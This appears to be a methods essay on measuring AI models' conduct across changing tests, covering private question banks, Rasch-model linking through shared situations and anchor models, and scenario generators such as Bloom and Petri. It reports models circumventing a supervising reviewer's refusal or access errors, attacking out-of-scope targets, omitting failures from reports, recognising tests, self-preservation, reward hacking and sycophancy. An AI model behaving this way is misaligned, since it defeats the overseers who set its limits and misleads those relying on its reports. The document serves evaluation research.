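OpenAI wrote several of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after it had finished training the model. One begins just after a supervising model has refused to let the assistant carry out an action. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs, usually by trying something very similar again, and Astra never did. In another test, the obstacle comes from the working environment, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

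Astra cannot have trained on these situations, so its scores are better evidence than an improvement on an old test would be. However, the scores are not independent of its training, because OpenAI decided both what to train for and what to test. It had penalised unauthorised actions in other training tasks and wanted to find out whether Astra would also avoid them in unfamiliar tasks, but its staff may still think of new situations that resemble those used in training.

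These tests also show a drawback of changing the questions. Sol's failure rate was 7.3 percent on the slightly updated refusal test that OpenAI later added to the card, compared with 5 percent on the earlier version. The difference may be due to the changes to the test, chance, or a later build of Sol, since OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions. Sol and Astra can still be compared fairly because both took each version. A tester who uses new situations can also keep the precision of paired questions, provided the old model is still available to answer them.

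For its fixed sets of jailbreaks, OpenAI used a different check. Half of the prompts in each set came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. If Astra had merely learned to recognise the style of the familiar attackers, it would do worse on the other half. OpenAI published only the combined scores, so readers cannot compare the two halves directly. They can, however, work out the largest gap that the combined scores allow. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, its refusal rate on the unfamiliar half would be

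2 × combined rate − 100

In one of the biological categories the combined rate is 97.3 percent, so Astra must have refused at least 94.6 percent of the unfamiliar attacker's prompts. In its weakest category the combined rate is 91.5 percent, which puts that minimum at 83 percent. Leaving sampling error aside, most of Astra's resistance therefore extends to an attacker it had not trained against, although the two sources of prompts may have resembled each other. The same calculation supports a much weaker conclusion about GPT-6 Luna, because its lowest combined rate, 73.0 percent, could mean 73 percent in each half, or 100 percent in one half and only 46 percent in the other.

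OpenAI also took new situations from real use. It collected 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each write that turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. Both models faced the same tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap. Real tasks also include situations that no test writer would have thought of. But serious misconduct was rare, at about one task in 740 for Sol. A tester would therefore need tens of thousands of tasks to see any change, and few people outside the large companies have access to that many.

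Outsiders can write new situations too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated security exercise in which Astra could attack outside targets that were not part of its task. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI had run a test with a similar purpose, in which it planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol attacked that target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and Astra often considered that the institute's exercise might be a simulation. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected fewer attacks than the institute found, which is a good reason to have people outside the company write some of the new situations.

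### Drawing from a private question bank

A tester with a large stock of unpublished questions can draw a new sample for each round. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, did this for 30 months on nearly 60 models. They collected 78,009 exam questions from Chinese universities and used a language model to expand them to more than 220,000, for instance by turning one multiple-choice question into several fill-in questions. Each model takes at least three tests of 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten subjects, usually within a week of its release. The researchers test fixed API snapshots, so the version behind each score is known.

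The design controls well for difficulty. If all samples come from the same bank by the same rules, they differ in difficulty only by chance, and with 1,000 questions those differences are small. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, the order of the models did not change. The argument is less secure over the full 30 months because the researchers kept adding questions, so the bank used to test models in 2025 was substantially different from the one used in 2023.

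Zhang and colleagues also claim to have shown that public tests are severely contaminated, but their evidence is weak. They compared their own ranking of six models with the ranking on C-Eval, a public Chinese test, and report a rank correlation of 0.657, though the ranks they print give 0.60. Six models are too few to tell whether this reflects a real disagreement between the tests or a little noise in each.

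They then tried to measure memorisation by blanking out parts of the questions and counting how many each model could complete. They write that the two models C-Eval ranked too high completed the most, but the published counts do not support this. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 of 1,000 C-Eval questions and Doubao-1.5 completed 117, yet C-Eval ranked DeepSeek-V3 two places lower than the private test did and Doubao-1.5 two places higher.

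The six models in that experiment restored an average of 109 questions from C-Eval and 82 from the private bank. This is some evidence of leakage, but the difference is modest and does not hold for every model. OpenAI's o3-mini restored 75 private questions and 45 from C-Eval. Models may restore private questions because they guess well, or because the original exams were already online when the researchers collected them.

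The project shows that a research group can maintain a fresh test for years and get stable rankings from it. However, it tests academic knowledge, and nobody has yet reported a comparable effort for conduct. Its question bank is also no longer private, because Zhang and colleagues have released all 220,000 questions.

### Keeping a fixed test secret

Supporters of fixed tests can answer much of this by proposing to keep the test unpublished, so that it cannot leak into training data through the web. OpenAI says one of its sets of laboratory questions is uncontaminated because the company and a partner wrote it themselves and never published it.

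This kind of secrecy does not stop people who see the scores from repeatedly tuning the assistant. The company in the earlier example could pick the best of its ten candidates from their scores alone, without reading any of the claims. If its staff can also read the failed conversations, they can write training examples based on them. Zhang and colleagues draw new questions for each run because, they warn, developers can learn to exploit a fixed private test over time.

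The protection a private test gives therefore depends on who holds it and how often the developer learns a score. An outside group that tests only released versions, and publishes one result for each, gives the developer little information for choosing between candidate versions. When a developer runs its own private test on every candidate, keeping the test secret gives hardly any protection. An outside group that tests an assistant through the API must also send its questions to the provider's servers and trust the provider not to keep and use them.

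Al-Lawati and colleagues also object that a private test makes independent checking harder. They would rather publish tests in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. The tester would release the intermediate values that a model computes while reading a question, instead of the question's text, and a translation step would adapt these values to other models. So far this is a proposal, and it would require direct access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders could not use it on an assistant they can reach only through an app or an API. It also would not stop a company from choosing whichever candidate scored best.

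Keeping test questions secret has a serious drawback, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor found the fault in the prime-number test because they could look at the questions. If the numbers had been secret, the mistake might have gone unchallenged for much longer. A tester can keep the questions secret during a round and publish them afterwards for others to check, but will then need new ones for the next round.

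## The case for linking old and new tests

A tester who publishes the questions from one round needs new ones for the next, and the new ones will be somewhat easier or harder than the old. Supporters of linking would still renew the test, then measure how much the new questions raised or lowered scores and correct for it. This requires an anchor shared by the two tests, which can be a situation that appears in both or a model tested on both.

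### Shared situations and the Rasch model

Psychologists who track people's abilities over the years face the same trade-off, because questions become less useful with reuse but scores on entirely new questions can't be compared with earlier ones. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, recommends using their solution for language models, which is to repeat some questions in each test and treat the difficulty of these anchor items as constant.

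The simplest statistical model for the job is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Applied to false claims, P is the probability that an assistant corrects a particular claim. The parameter θ (theta) describes the assistant, and is higher the more readily it corrects people. The parameter b describes the claim, and is higher the more strongly the claim tempts models to agree. An assistant whose θ equals b corrects the claim half the time. Rearranging the formula gives

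ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A rate of 50 percent is 0 logits, 70 percent is 0.85 and 80 percent is 1.39.

Only the difference between θ and b affects the probability. If every assistant became more willing to correct people by one logit, and every claim became harder to correct by one logit, all the scores would stay the same. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) fits a more elaborate model of this family to the answers of 114 language models, and fixes the scale by pulling the models' average θ towards zero. This works for a single analysis, but if a tester did it separately in every round, an improvement shared by all the assistants would not show up, because their average would be zero each time. The tester can avoid this by using the situations that appear in both rounds as anchors and holding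 their b constant, which gives the two rounds a common zero point.

Suppose the spring version of an assistant agrees with 30 percent of 1,000 false claims, and the autumn version agrees with 20 percent of 1,000 new ones. The tester also gives the autumn version 200 of the spring claims.

| | 200 repeated claims | 1,000 new claims |
|---|---|---|
| Spring version corrects | 70% (0.85 logits) | not tested |
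| Autumn version corrects | 75% (1.10 logits) | 80% (1.39 logits) |

Leaving chance and contamination aside, the rise from 0.85 to 1.10 on the repeated claims must come from the assistant, so its θ has gone up by 0.25. The autumn version scores 0.29 logits higher on the new claims than on the repeated ones, so the new claims are easier by that amount. Adding 0.29 to the spring version's 0.85 gives 1.14 logits, or 76 percent. The spring version would therefore have agreed with about 24 percent of the new claims. Of the 10-point fall in agreement, some 6 points come from easier claims and 4 from the assistant. (This treats all the claims in a group as equally difficult. A full analysis estimates b for each one.)

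The 1,000 new claims add nothing to the estimate of how the assistant changed. The spring version never answered them, so their difficulty could account for any score the autumn version gets on them. The estimate of 0.25 logits comes from the 200 repeated claims, and without pairing the answers its 95 percent margin is 0.44 logits either way. The tester would need to repeat about 600 claims to reduce the margin to 0.25. A link through shared situations is therefore no more precise than a fixed test of those situations alone, and a supporter of fixed tests may reasonably ask why the tester should include new ones.

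By autumn the tester knows how difficult the new claims are relative to the old ones, so the tester can use some of the new claims as anchors the following spring and retire the old ones. The whole test can change over a few years while its scores stay on the same scale.

Federiakin proposes linking the two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard, a public ranking of language models whose organisers replaced its benchmarks with harder ones. He would use tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench as anchors because, he says, the two versions partly share it. But the six benchmarks he lists for the first version do not include BIG-Bench, so the two versions do not seem to share these tasks. Testers have to decide which situations to carry over before they replace a test; otherwise they have to run old models again.

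### Shared models

The other way to link the two tests is to run an old model on the new one. If the tester only wants to compare that model with its successor, their scores can be compared directly, without a statistical model, because both were run on the new test. The link matters for all the other models, which were run on only one of the tests.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use shared models to link thousands of questions. Their system, ATLAS, shortens ability tests by choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. This requires an estimate of every question's difficulty beforehand, and estimating thousands at once would take too much computing. The researchers therefore divide each benchmark into groups of at least 100 questions and analyse each group separately, which gives each group its own scale. Because all the models have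 answered all the questions, the researchers can then shift and stretch the scales until they line up.

Once all the questions are on one scale, two models can answer different questions and still receive comparable scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ATLAS used just 41 of 5,600 questions and came within 0.157, on average, of the estimate from the full set, on a scale where the models range from about −3 to 3. Someone testing assistants could use a bank of questions like this to give each version different situations. Li and colleagues also report that their difficulty estimates carry over reasonably well to newer models and to model families not used in the calibration, which would help.

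Linking tests of conduct is harder. Li and colleagues linked parts of the same benchmark and had complete answers from more than 3,000 models, whereas a link between rounds depends on the few models that took both tests. The statistical model Li and colleagues used also has three parameters per question, because it allows for guessing and for differences in how sharply questions separate strong models from weak ones. A tester with a dozen assistant versions could not estimate so many parameters. Federiakin deals with the same shortage of models by analysing averages over whole groups of questions. An average error of 0.157 is small against a range of 6, but it could still hide the difference between an assistant and its next update.

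The large companies already run old models on new tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces a new set of conversations about elections and reports that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic must have run the older model on the new material. The company's broader automated audit, in which one model probes another in simulated situations, compares Opus 5 with three earlier models. Each model goes through about 3,200 sessions, drawn from a list of about 1,600 scenarios. The equal numbers suggest that all four models faced the same list but do not prove that Anthropic reruns the old models whenever it edits a scenario. To connect these scores with those in an earlier card, a reader would need to know which version of the list was used for each score.

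Linking can correct for only some of the changes that led OpenAI to warn against comparing scores across system cards. If a dataset has become harder, an old model's scores on both versions show by how much. If a grader has changed, the company can regrade the old replies with the new one. But if the policy has changed, the new score measures obedience to different rules and cannot be converted into a measure of obedience to the old ones.

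An example is OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks. The company had expanded its list of misconduct categories from 6 to 11, so the same conversation could now receive more flags than before. OpenAI applied the longer list to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so their results can be compared with each other, but not with those of models in earlier cards.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as an anchor

OpenAI's refusal test, called Auto-review, exists in two versions. Sol took both, but the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna has a published score only on the slightly updated one. With Sol as the anchor, a reader can estimate how often Luna would have tried to get round the refusal on the original:

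| | Rate | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, original version | 5.0% | −2.94 |
| Sol, updated version | 7.3% | −2.54 |
| Shift caused by the update | | +0.40 |
| Luna, updated version | 4.3% | −3.10 |
| Luna, original version (estimated) | 2.9% | −3.51 |

The update multiplied the odds of a violation by about 1.5, so the calculation divides Luna's odds by the same factor.

The estimate is less certain than it looks. Sol's two rates differ by only 2.3 points, and chance may explain much of that. OpenAI also reports that Sol exploited a badly configured reviewer in 0.3 percent of cases on each version, which requires at least 286 runs. With 300 independent runs per version, the 95 percent margin on the shift would be 0.68 logits either way, and the two versions might well be equally difficult. With 1,000 runs, the margin would be 0.37 logits, barely small enough to rule out equal difficulty. Luna's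 estimate is subject to this uncertainty as well as its own. If every figure came from 300 runs, Luna's rate on the original could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 percent, which is too wide a range to tell whether it was better or worse than Sol's. Sol itself may also have changed between the two tests.

Astra cannot replace Sol as the anchor because it never tried to get round the refusal on either version. The logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity, and adding any shift leaves it unchanged. No violations in 300 runs would mean that Astra's true rate is probably below 1 percent, but it might be one in two hundred or one in a million. If Astra's successor also scored zero, the test could not show which was safer.

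Land and Bikel had the same problem with single questions. Before fitting their model, they removed 1,685 questions, 8 percent of the total, because every text-generating model had given the same answer. A large share of these were safety questions. A tester picking anchors for a conduct test therefore has to choose situations in which some assistants still misbehave, even if that leaves out the situations people care about most.

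A single anchor has another weakness that more runs would not fix. Sol's results alone cannot show whether the update made the test harder for all models or added situations that happen to be hard for Sol. In the second case, applying Sol's shift to Luna is wrong. A second anchor model provides a check, because under the Rasch model a change in the test moves every model by the same number of logits.

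OpenAI's replay of staff tasks allows this check. The company recorded how often a model's written reasoning showed suspicion that it was being tested, first on 54,218 tasks and later on 50,319 when it added GPT-6 Sol to the comparison.

| Reasoning shows suspicion of a test | 54,218 tasks | 50,319 tasks | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | 2.56% | −0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 8.83% | −0.09 |
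| GPT-6 Sol | 5.2% (estimated) | 4.76% | |

The two anchors agree almost exactly, although one rate is more than three times the other, so the estimate for GPT-6 Sol is fairly trustworthy. The agreement is unsurprising because the two sets of tasks probably overlap a good deal. A renewed test would rarely resemble the old one so closely.

On another test, the anchor models give different estimates of how much the difficulty changed. OpenAI gives a model a task that requires a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the model fails to mention this in its final message. On the original version, at the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. In figures published after OpenAI updated the test, Sol fails in 77.8 percent of runs and Astra in 1.6 percent, a ratio of 49. An equal change in difficulty for both models could explain these results only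 if Sol had originally failed in about 96 percent of runs and Astra in nearly 10 percent. The update would then have made the test 1.9 logits easier, a large change for a slight revision. If Sol's original rate was lower than that, the update affected the two models differently. For example, if Sol failed in about 78 percent of runs both times, the difficulty stayed the same for Sol but fell by 1.6 logits for Astra. A reader with only one of these models as an anchor would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

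A reader also cannot use the shift on one test to correct another. In the same update, Sol's rate on the planted-target test rose from 55.4 to 59.6 percent, or 0.17 logits, which is less than half the shift on the Auto-review test. Even this figure is doubtful, because OpenAI describes the first rate as counting substantial attacks and the second as counting attempts.

### Contaminated anchors

People who prefer fresh tests will point out that the shared situations used as anchors are old, so everything that makes a fixed test less reliable over time also affects them. Suppose that the company in the earlier example had trained the autumn version on the spring claims, and that this alone raised its rate on the repeated claims from 70 to 75 percent. Otherwise the assistant is the same as before. The tester would still report an improvement of 0.25 logits. The new claims are really 0.54 logits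 easier than the old ones, but the tester would estimate the difference at 0.29 and attribute the remaining 0.25 to improvement in the assistant. The tester would therefore take the results on the new claims as confirming an improvement that never happened, even though nobody trained the assistant on those claims.

Shared models are safer in one respect, because a model that no longer changes cannot have trained on situations written after its release. Training on test situations therefore cannot have raised its score on the new test, but it may have raised its score on the old one. If so, the model would do worse on the new test for that reason alone, and the tester would overestimate how hard the new test is. When the tester converted later models' scores to the old scale, the converted scores would be too high.

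Testers can look for damaged anchors by comparing them with one another. If the company had trained on only 20 of the 200 repeated claims, those 20 would have become much easier for its assistant than the other 180, and the tester could drop them. Psychologists use a similar check to find questions that are harder for one group of people than for another group of equal ability, a problem they call differential item functioning. Federiakin expects to find such questions with language models too, because models with different designs and training data may process the same question differently. The check fails if contamination has made all the anchors easier by the same amount. Comparing the assistant with one from another company might then reveal the problem, if that company had not also trained on the claims.

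Wrong answer keys can also help show whether a model has learned a benchmark. A capable model should disagree with a wrong key, so one that keeps agreeing has probably learned the key or the habits of the people who wrote it. Land and Bikel examined reward models, which developers use to score other models' replies during training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 percent of the wrong keys they had detected, compared with 38 percent for its peers. They consider accidental contamination and excessive tuning to the benchmark equally possible, and they doubt that answers alone can distinguish the two. In a test of sycophancy, the equivalent would be an assistant that "corrects" users on true claims that the test makers had mistakenly listed as false.

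### Long chains and missing models

A trend that runs over many rounds needs many links, and each one adds an error. With 1,000 runs per version, the shift in the Auto-review example would have a standard error of 0.19 logits. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the standard error after k links is

0.19 × √k

After nine links, or three years for an assistant updated three times a year, the standard error is 0.57 logits and the 95 percent margin is 1.1 logits. A rate of 5 percent on the latest test could therefore correspond to anything from 2 to 14 percent on the first. Errors that are always in the same direction grow faster. If contaminated anchors exaggerate the improvement by 0.1 logits in each round, the total exaggeration after nine rounds is 0.9 logits, which the calculated margin does not include.

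Linking each new test to the first one as well as to the latest reduces the number of links across which errors can add up. But it also means reusing some of the first situations for years, and those are the most likely to leak. A tester has to choose between accumulating many small linking errors and relying on a few old situations, and the better choice depends on how well those situations stay secret.

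Long-lived anchor models would avoid this dilemma, but providers withdraw old commercial models, so the new test has to be ready while the old model still runs. Outsiders may also lack the access they need. When Apollo Research, an independent testing group, measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested, it used GPT-5.5 for comparison instead of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol because it could not see Sol's reasoning (OpenAI's card for Astra).

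Freely downloadable models don't have this problem, since a tester can keep a copy and run it in every round, but they are imperfect anchors for commercial assistants. A small model from 2024 may fail so often that its score is stuck at the opposite end of the scale from Astra's. It may also react to a change in the test quite differently from a large assistant of 2026. A tester who keeps several such models, of different sizes and from different developers, can at least check whether their scores shift in the same way.

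### Conduct on more than one scale

The Rasch model describes each assistant by a single number, θ, and so ranks the assistants in the same order in every situation. Federiakin's results suggest that a single number describes conduct poorly. He fitted one common factor to the scores of 3,792 models on the six benchmarks in the leaderboard's first version. The factor explained more than 80 percent of the differences between models on four benchmarks, which test science, general knowledge and common sense, and 55 percent on a maths test. It explained only about 42 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions and is the closest of the six to a test of conduct. The single factor also fitted the data poorly overall. A tester who linked old and new tests through this factor could therefore infer little about truthfulness from a rise in the linked score.

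In Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with earlier models, the ranking also depended on the behaviour measured. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. When users insisted on something it knew to be wrong, it gave in more often than Sonnet 5. A tester who combined these behaviours in one θ would get a ranking that depended on how many situations of each kind the test contained, and could mistake a change in that mixture for a change in the models.

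The formula also assumes that a higher θ always makes the good response more likely. That assumption suits the refusal test, where fewer violations are always better, but not a test of agreement with users. If all the anchors were false claims, a linked scale would show only improvement, even for a model like the one in Buchan's experiment, which also became less likely to affirm true statements. A tester could instead keep two scales, one for false claims and one for true claims, each with its own anchors.

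The same reasoning applies to every behaviour the tester wants to track over time, and each additional scale needs enough anchors and runs for a precise link. Anthropic's judge model scores conversations on several dozen dimensions. Hardly anyone would have the resources to link all of them reliably, so a tester would have to choose a few behaviours to track and report the others only as comparisons within a round.

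## Whether two generated sets measure the same behaviour

Linking can correct for a new set that is harder or easier than the old one, but only if both sets measure the same behaviour. Suppose the spring claims come from users who are simply mistaken, while many of the autumn claims come from users in distress. An assistant might readily correct a mistaken user but humour a distressed one, and a shift in logits cannot convert a measure of one tendency into a measure of the other. The size of this risk depends on how the testers produce new situations.

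### What each method holds constant

Testers can write situations by hand, change the details of a template, or have a language model generate situations from a seed, which is a written specification of the behaviour and the kind of conversation they want.

| Method | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| People write each situation | The description of the behaviour, if the writers share one | Topic, wording, pressure on the assistant, the writers' habits |
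| People or programs change details in a template | The plot, and the point at which the assistant can misbehave | Names, places, tools, or one chosen feature such as urgency |
| A model generates situations from a seed | The description, the settings and any examples | The scenario, the user and usually every line of the conversation |

Writing by hand gives people the most control, but another team may write a rather different test from the same description. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how the company's researchers write seeds for Petri, its automated auditing tool. They collect ideas widely, try drafts on a few models and revise them after reading the conversations. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet because these misbehave more readily. If the researchers keep the seeds that make older models misbehave, the set will tend to make newer models look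 better than they are, as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks do.

Templates keep more of the test constant. *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for a generation tool from Meridian Labs, describes two ready-made changes. "Noise" alters an unimportant detail, such as the user's name, and "emotional pressure" adds urgency or strong feeling to the request. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants of a prompt to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. Adding emotional pressure could meet all these conditions and still change what a sycophancy test measures, because giving in to pressure is part of sycophancy. Templates also protect less against contamination, because training a model on one version is almost the same as training it on the others.

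Generation from a seed allows the most variation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each seed fixes the behaviour and the scoring rubric but includes an instruction for the auditor, the model that plays the user, to invent a new scenario. For jailbreaks, the auditor makes one clearly harmful request and invents a disguise for it. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on how persuasive the auditor makes the disguise.

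### A sycophancy seed in Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that turns a seed into a complete test. One seed concerns "delusional sycophancy", in which an assistant confirms and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. The seed includes two real examples of health-related sycophancy, sets the conversation length at five turns, and does not let the tested model reason before it answers. Claude Opus 4.1 carried out all four stages.

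In the understanding stage, Opus reads the description and examples and explains in writing how the behaviour appears and why it matters. In the ideation stage, it invents scenarios, each with a setting, a user and instructions for the tested model. One scenario might involve a user who believes he can communicate telepathically with his pet. In the rollout stage, Opus writes the system prompt and the user's opening message, then plays the user. The conversation ends when it reaches the maximum length or Opus decides that the behaviour has appeared. In the judgment stage, Opus scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of delusional sycophancy. Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

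Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on this behaviour and three others: sabotage on instruction, self-preservation, and favouring oneself when acting as a judge. They generated three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, which makes 4,800 conversations about delusions alone. With only three suites, the true standard deviation of a single model's results could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. But the observed deviation was small for most of the 64 combinations of model and behaviour, which suggests that Opus 4.1 writes a test of about the same severity when given the same seed again.

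Gupta and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect real differences in behaviour. They used system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 ten odd habits, one at a time, and hid these instructions from the models that conducted and judged the conversations. They then generated three suites of 50 conversations for each altered model and its unaltered counterpart. Bloom's scores distinguished the two for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often as the altered one.

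That was a fairly easy test. The altered models' instructions used the same description of the habit as the seed, and a model instructed to flatter people differs from the unaltered model far more than most assistants differ from their next version. A tool could pass this test and still miss a drift of a few points.

The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that scored most conversations a point too high could rank them almost perfectly and still push many of them over the threshold of 7. Opus and the human labels agreed best at the two ends of the scale, though, which helps when a threshold decides the result.

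### Why the same seed gives different conversations

With fixed prompts, only the tested model's replies vary between runs. In Bloom, the ideation model can also generate different scenarios each time, and the auditor's messages depend on the tested model's replies. In a scenario about telepathy, for example, the simulated user may insist it is real if the assistant doubts it, or say that his dog has given him medical advice if the assistant goes along. Two versions of an assistant can therefore start from the same scenario but be tested on different user messages.

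Generated conversations can differ even in length. In an experiment on self-preference with conversations of up to 25 turns, the auditor stopped 45 percent of them early because it had prematurely classified the behaviour as present.

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with a very high or very low average score gave similar scores each time, while those in the middle varied a good deal. This is partly because an average near 1 or 10 leaves little room for variation. But a small change between versions would often show up in the middle scenarios, so a tester who wants a sensitive set has to accept a noisier one or repeat each scenario more often.

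Whether to run more repeats or add more scenarios depends on the test. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the choice of question caused more variation than generating the answer again for each of the five models tested. On a second benchmark, generating the answer again caused more variation for four of the five.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used an auditing tool called SimpleAudit to measure how much scores varied between repeated runs of a fixed set of scenarios. For models with normal safety training, the score from one run typically lay 8.3 points (out of 100) from the average of ten runs, and the average of nine of those runs lay only 0.9 points from it. Nine of the ten runs must average close to all ten because they are mostly the same data, so the 0.9-point gap does not support the paper's conclusion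 that ten runs are enough to settle the score within about a point. If single runs vary this much, two separate averages of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points.

A tester who needs identical conditions can limit how much the test varies between runs. Bloom can write exact prompts for single-turn tests and use them word for word, and Meridian Labs suggests keeping generated scenarios for later runs, although the auditor still improvises in longer conversations. In the current version of Bloom, which runs on Petri's software, the ideation stage also writes the judge's rubric. Regenerating everything therefore changes the scoring standard as well as the situations, so a tester who wants comparable scores should keep the old rubric.

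### Changing the models that write and run the test

A tester cannot count on using the same models to generate every round, because providers withdraw old ones. Changing the ideation model can change the scenarios, even when the description of the behaviour stays the same. Gupta and colleagues gave four models the same description of political bias and had each write 100 scenarios. GPT-5's questions were almost all politically neutral. Grok 4 wrote more questions slanted towards the Democrats than the other models did, and Kimi-K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Most of the questions from Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were requests for opinions, while most of those from GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 were about policy.

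Other settings also changed the questions. Letting Opus search the web made them more neutral, and showing it two politically charged examples made them more charged on both sides. *Bloom* says in its main text that the amount of reasoning during ideation made no meaningful difference, but its appendix reports that switching reasoning off produced the most even political balance.

Changing the auditor can alter the result even if the scenarios stay the same. Gupta and colleagues used four models as auditors, with the same 50 scenarios for each of three odd habits, and kept Opus 4.1 as the judge. One habit was becoming more cheerful during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the altered model scored about 1 point higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale. With the other auditors, the difference was about 6 points. A tester who switched to GPT-5 between rounds would have concluded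 that the habit had almost disappeared.

The background material given to the auditor also affects scores. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding assistants for reward hacking, which here means completing an impossible task by an unintended workaround. For one pairing of auditor and tested model, giving the auditor an open-source codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. For another, giving the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving it only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the same rise. Each average comes from about 20 conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are larger than most changes a tester would hope to detect between two versions of an assistant.

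### Petri 2.0 as a changed instrument

Petri explores a model's conduct more broadly than Bloom does. Its auditor works through a list of seeds on many subjects, and a judge scores each conversation on several dozen dimensions. In version 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic rewrote old seeds and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. It also added a realism filter to reduce test recognition, which is when a model notices that it is being tested. The filter is a model that checks the auditor's messages before the tested model sees them and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting.

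Anthropic tested the rewritten seeds and the filter on ten models, without the 70 new seeds. The rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 21.7 percent with the rewritten seeds alone, 37.2 percent with the filter alone and 47.3 percent with both. These falls are relative, so a model that had remarked on being tested in 20 percent of conversations would do so in 10.5 percent after a fall of 47.3 percent.

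For most models, rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar, but several took less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and found a likely reason. To make the scenarios more realistic, they had moved the opportunities for such actions to a later point and surrounded them with mundane material, and some models simply missed or ignored them. The measured rate is roughly a product:

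rate of misconduct = share of opportunities noticed × share of those taken

A model that notices 90 percent of the opportunities and acts on half of those it notices will act on 45 percent overall. If it notices only 60 percent in the new version, the overall rate falls to 30 percent, even though it still acts on half of those it notices. A tester can separate noticing from acting by recording whether the model opened the file or read the message that contained the opportunity.

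Anthropic says that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their level depends on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Suppose that 20 of the 111 older seeds give a model a chance to flatter the user and none of the 70 new ones does. A model that flattered the user in all 20 would score 18 percent on the old list and 11 percent on the full list of 181. Comparing two models on the same list avoids this problem, but the size of the gap between their scores still depends on the mix of seeds.

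Researchers also adapt Petri. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 101 of 173 seeds and 8 of 38 dimensions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) starts from the 181 seeds of version 2.0, drops 32 and draws 50 of the rest at random. It also stops the auditor from rewinding a conversation to try another approach, which Petri normally allows. These changes suit each study's purpose, but Petri scores from two different studies may have little in common besides the software.

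The software changed again in May 2026, when Petri 3.0 came out and Anthropic transferred the project to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can now run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in actual use. Scores from the old and new versions therefore need linking, like those of any other renewed test.

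### Running the same models on several sets

Gautam and colleagues treat a test with different scenarios, or a different rubric, auditor or judge, as a new instrument whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated the influence on the score as 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures need not add up to 1 because each is calculated separately. They did not estimate the influence of the scenarios because their budget allowed only one set of eight for this experiment.

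A tester can fill this gap by generating several sets in one round and running every model on all of them. The table shows invented results for a test of agreement with false claims, with 1,000 conversations in each cell.

| Agrees with false claims | Set A | Set B | Set C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring version | 30% | 36% | 27% | 31% |
| Autumn version | 20% | 28% | 15% | 21% |
| Rival assistant | 25% | 24% | 32% | 27% |

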